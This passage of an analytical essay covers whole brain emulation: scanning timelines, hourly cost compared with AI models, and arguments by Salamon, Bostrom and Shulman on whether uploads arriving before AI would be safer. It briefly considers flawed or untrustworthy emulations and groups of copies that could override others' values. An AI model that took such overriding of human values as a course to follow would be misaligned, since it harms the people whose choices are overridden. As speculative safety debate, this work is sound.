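More microscopes would shorten the third step, but the chemistry alone would still take several weeks. The memo also gives reasons to doubt that a superintelligence could find a gentler method, such as scanning a living brain. Functional magnetic resonance imaging can't resolve anything smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre, and light microscopes can't image deep enough. Petabytes of data would also have to leave the living brain without damaging it, and nobody knows of a signal that could carry so much.

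Most of the experiments in the first step would be about learning. Models of how a neuron responds from one moment to the next are fairly good, but the rules by which synapses change over hours and days are poorly understood. A laboratory can measure such a change only by growing neurons, stimulating them in a known way, and then killing them to examine them, which gives one data point. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and nobody knows how many are needed to work out the rules. In principle an AI could simulate the molecules instead, but with current methods each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the real experiment.

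The memo's total is about six months if everything works the first time and someone spends around $10 billion on equipment, and more than a year if it doesn't. Several steps have to happen in order, because there is little point in testing a mouse emulation before the learning rules are roughly right, or in destroying a human brain before the mouse emulation works. A careful team might also want to test monkey emulations.

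Schons and the memo don't really contradict each other, because Schons is thinking of human-run laboratories with something like today's funding, while the memo assumes a superintelligence and thousands of machines working in parallel. Forecasters on will_aldred's (2024) Metaculus question are much more pessimistic than the memo, giving human mind uploading a 1% chance within five years of general AI. But they are guessing whether anyone will do it, whereas the memo estimates how fast people could. Once AI can do the work, few companies would have a commercial reason to spend $10 billion on copying a person.

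### What an hour of an emulated person would cost

Price is a large part of the reason. The five-compartment emulation needs about 34,000 H100 GPUs, which cost $68,000 an hour at $2 each. The memo assumes some further savings and uses 20,000 GPUs, or $40,000 an hour. It estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so a person-hour of work would cost $8,000 at that speed and $40,000 at human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, 40 to 200 times less.

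Forty-one forecasters gave a median estimate of about $5,300 for the cost of an hour of experience for the first emulated human, with a range of $90 to $236,000 (Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated*). That median is still 27 times what the professional charges for an hour. Sandberg thought an emulation would begin to compete with people when the computer needed to run it cost about $1 million. Exascale supercomputers, which have about the right computing power, cost some $600 million.

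AI would be much harder for emulated people to compete with. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 word fragments, and at $10 to $30 per million fragments a leading model would write it for 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person who took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, more than a million times as much, though the person's document might be better. The 20,000 GPUs that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could together run only about 2,000 emulated people.

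Hardware will get cheaper. The cost of computing has to fall 340-fold to bring $68,000 down to $200, which would take about 16 years on the roadmap's trend for ordinary computers. That estimate is optimistic because most of the cost is memory, which has improved more slowly than arithmetic. If Schons is right about the late 2040s, the first emulated people might therefore cost about as much as living workers. But cheaper hardware also makes AI cheaper, so it would do little to close the gap with AI.

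Distilling the emulation into a smaller network might close some of the gap. According to the memo, this is plausible for what a person would do in the next few seconds, but much less so for how their beliefs and memories would develop over years. To collect examples of those long-term changes, engineers would have to run the emulated person for years at full price, which would raise moral questions if the emulation can feel. The human brain is also unlikely to be an especially efficient design for office work, and a faithful copy would reproduce its inefficiencies. Much of the brain controls a body, and it had to grow from cells and survive on a limited supply of food.

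### Why some people want uploads first

Emulations could still be worth having for reasons other than cheap labour. Schons hopes that researchers could use them to test ideas about mental illness before trying them on patients. Someone who wants to survive as an upload does not need uploading to come before AI. The people who wanted it to come first were mostly worried about safety. Salamon reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at a 2009 conference, the vast majority of workshop participants thought emulation would be a safer way into the age of general AI. The participants were hardly a neutral sample, but they had serious arguments.

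An emulated person would start with human values, while an AI built from scratch might have almost any goals. Psychologists already know a great deal about people, so institutions could choose candidates carefully and prepare rules in advance. Supervisors could test an emulation, restart it from a saved state and test it again. Trusted emulated researchers could then work on AI safety much faster than biological ones. In Salamon's example, a country leads in emulation by four years, about the lead the United States had in developing the atomic bomb. If it ran its researchers a thousand times faster than normal, they would have 4,000 years to work out how to build AI safely.

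That number is far too high for 2026 hardware. An emulated human brain could run at most about eight times faster than a biological one, so a four-year lead would give at most about 32 subjective years. Salamon assumed that hardware would accumulate before emulation arrived. That may still happen, but each extra chip also adds to the traffic between chips.

Bostrom's discussion of the safety case, which *Superintelligence 27* summarises, is more doubtful. We understand how ordinary people behave, but we would know much less about emulations altered to make them cleverer. An emulation might also become useful before it became faithful, since doing a job well probably takes less accuracy than preserving a person's conscience. Shulman (2012) considers this problem in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, asking whether the first, flawed emulations could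 help to build better ones.

The memo compares the danger to the effects of drugs. Common antidepressants change how people respond to emotion, sedatives can stop them forming memories, and a small change to a single enzyme measurably affects how they think. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might resemble someone on such a drug for years. According to the memo, uploading might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". This would be hard to detect in a short test, because the errors would build up as the emulation learned. An expert interviewed by the McGovern Institute notes that scientists have no agreed standard for when a copy is good enough, and worries that people could hand over decisions about their lives to a digital model that isn't really them.

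A perfect copy of a human mind might not be safe either. People can be cruel, and no one has had to cope with being copied a thousand times. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how competition could favour groups of copies whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such groups might solve problems that countries can't agree on, but they could also override everyone else's values.

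The memo also argues that developers can see much more of what goes on inside a language model than inside a person, which would make AI easier to trust than an emulation. This is its least convincing point, because an emulation is also a program, and its owners could read every number in it. They would struggle to work out what the numbers meant, but developers have the same difficulty with language models.

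Even if emulation were safe, emulated people would probably go on to design AI, starting what Bostrom calls a second transition. It might be gentler than the first, because the emulations overseeing it would be fast, numerous and closer in ability to the new AI than we are. But it would add its own risks to those of making emulations, and he was unsure whether the total would be lower than if AI were built first. Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first, and concluded only that speeding it up was worth investigating. Schons first became interested in emulation as a way to give AI human values, but says he is now less sure about this because AI is moving so fast.

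### If AI development stopped

Uploading could still come first if governments agreed to halt AI development. The memo treats this as the best case for funding emulation now and tries to calculate its value. Suppose a halt has the same chance h of collapsing in every month, and that building emulations takes T months. Research done in advance that saves Δ months helps only if the halt would have lasted T − Δ months but not T. For small Δ, the probability of that is about

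hΔ × e^(−hT),

which is largest when h = 1/T, where it equals Δ/(eT). The memo guesses that $100 million spent before human-level AI would save about 0.3 months, because a later AI could redo most of the work quickly. With T at 12 months, the probability is at most 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%. The memo lowers this to 0.3%, since a halt is unlikely to be of exactly the most favourable length. It then multiplies by a 1% chance that the world agrees on a halt in which emulations would be useful, and by a 10-percentage-point reduction in the risk of disaster if they arrive in time. The result is a reduction in risk of about three in a million.

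The inputs are guesses, and if a halt is ten times more likely, the answer is ten times larger. The 12-month figure is a more serious problem because it depends on a superintelligent AI being available to do the work. If governments stopped AI development before that point, emulation would go at the speed of ordinary neuroscience, and the halt would have to last until the late 2040s even on Schons's optimistic dates. Few international agreements last that long when breaking them is so profitable. Early research would save more in a long halt, since no AI would be there to redo the work, so the memo's figure is probably too low for that case.

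Such a halt would also make the spillover argument relevant again. Today AI companies have faster ways to improve their models than reading neuroscience papers, but a ban on larger training runs would make a more efficient, brain-like learning method extremely valuable. Governments would then have to stop emulation laboratories from helping to build the AI the ban was meant to prevent, even though both kinds of work use the same scans and recordings.
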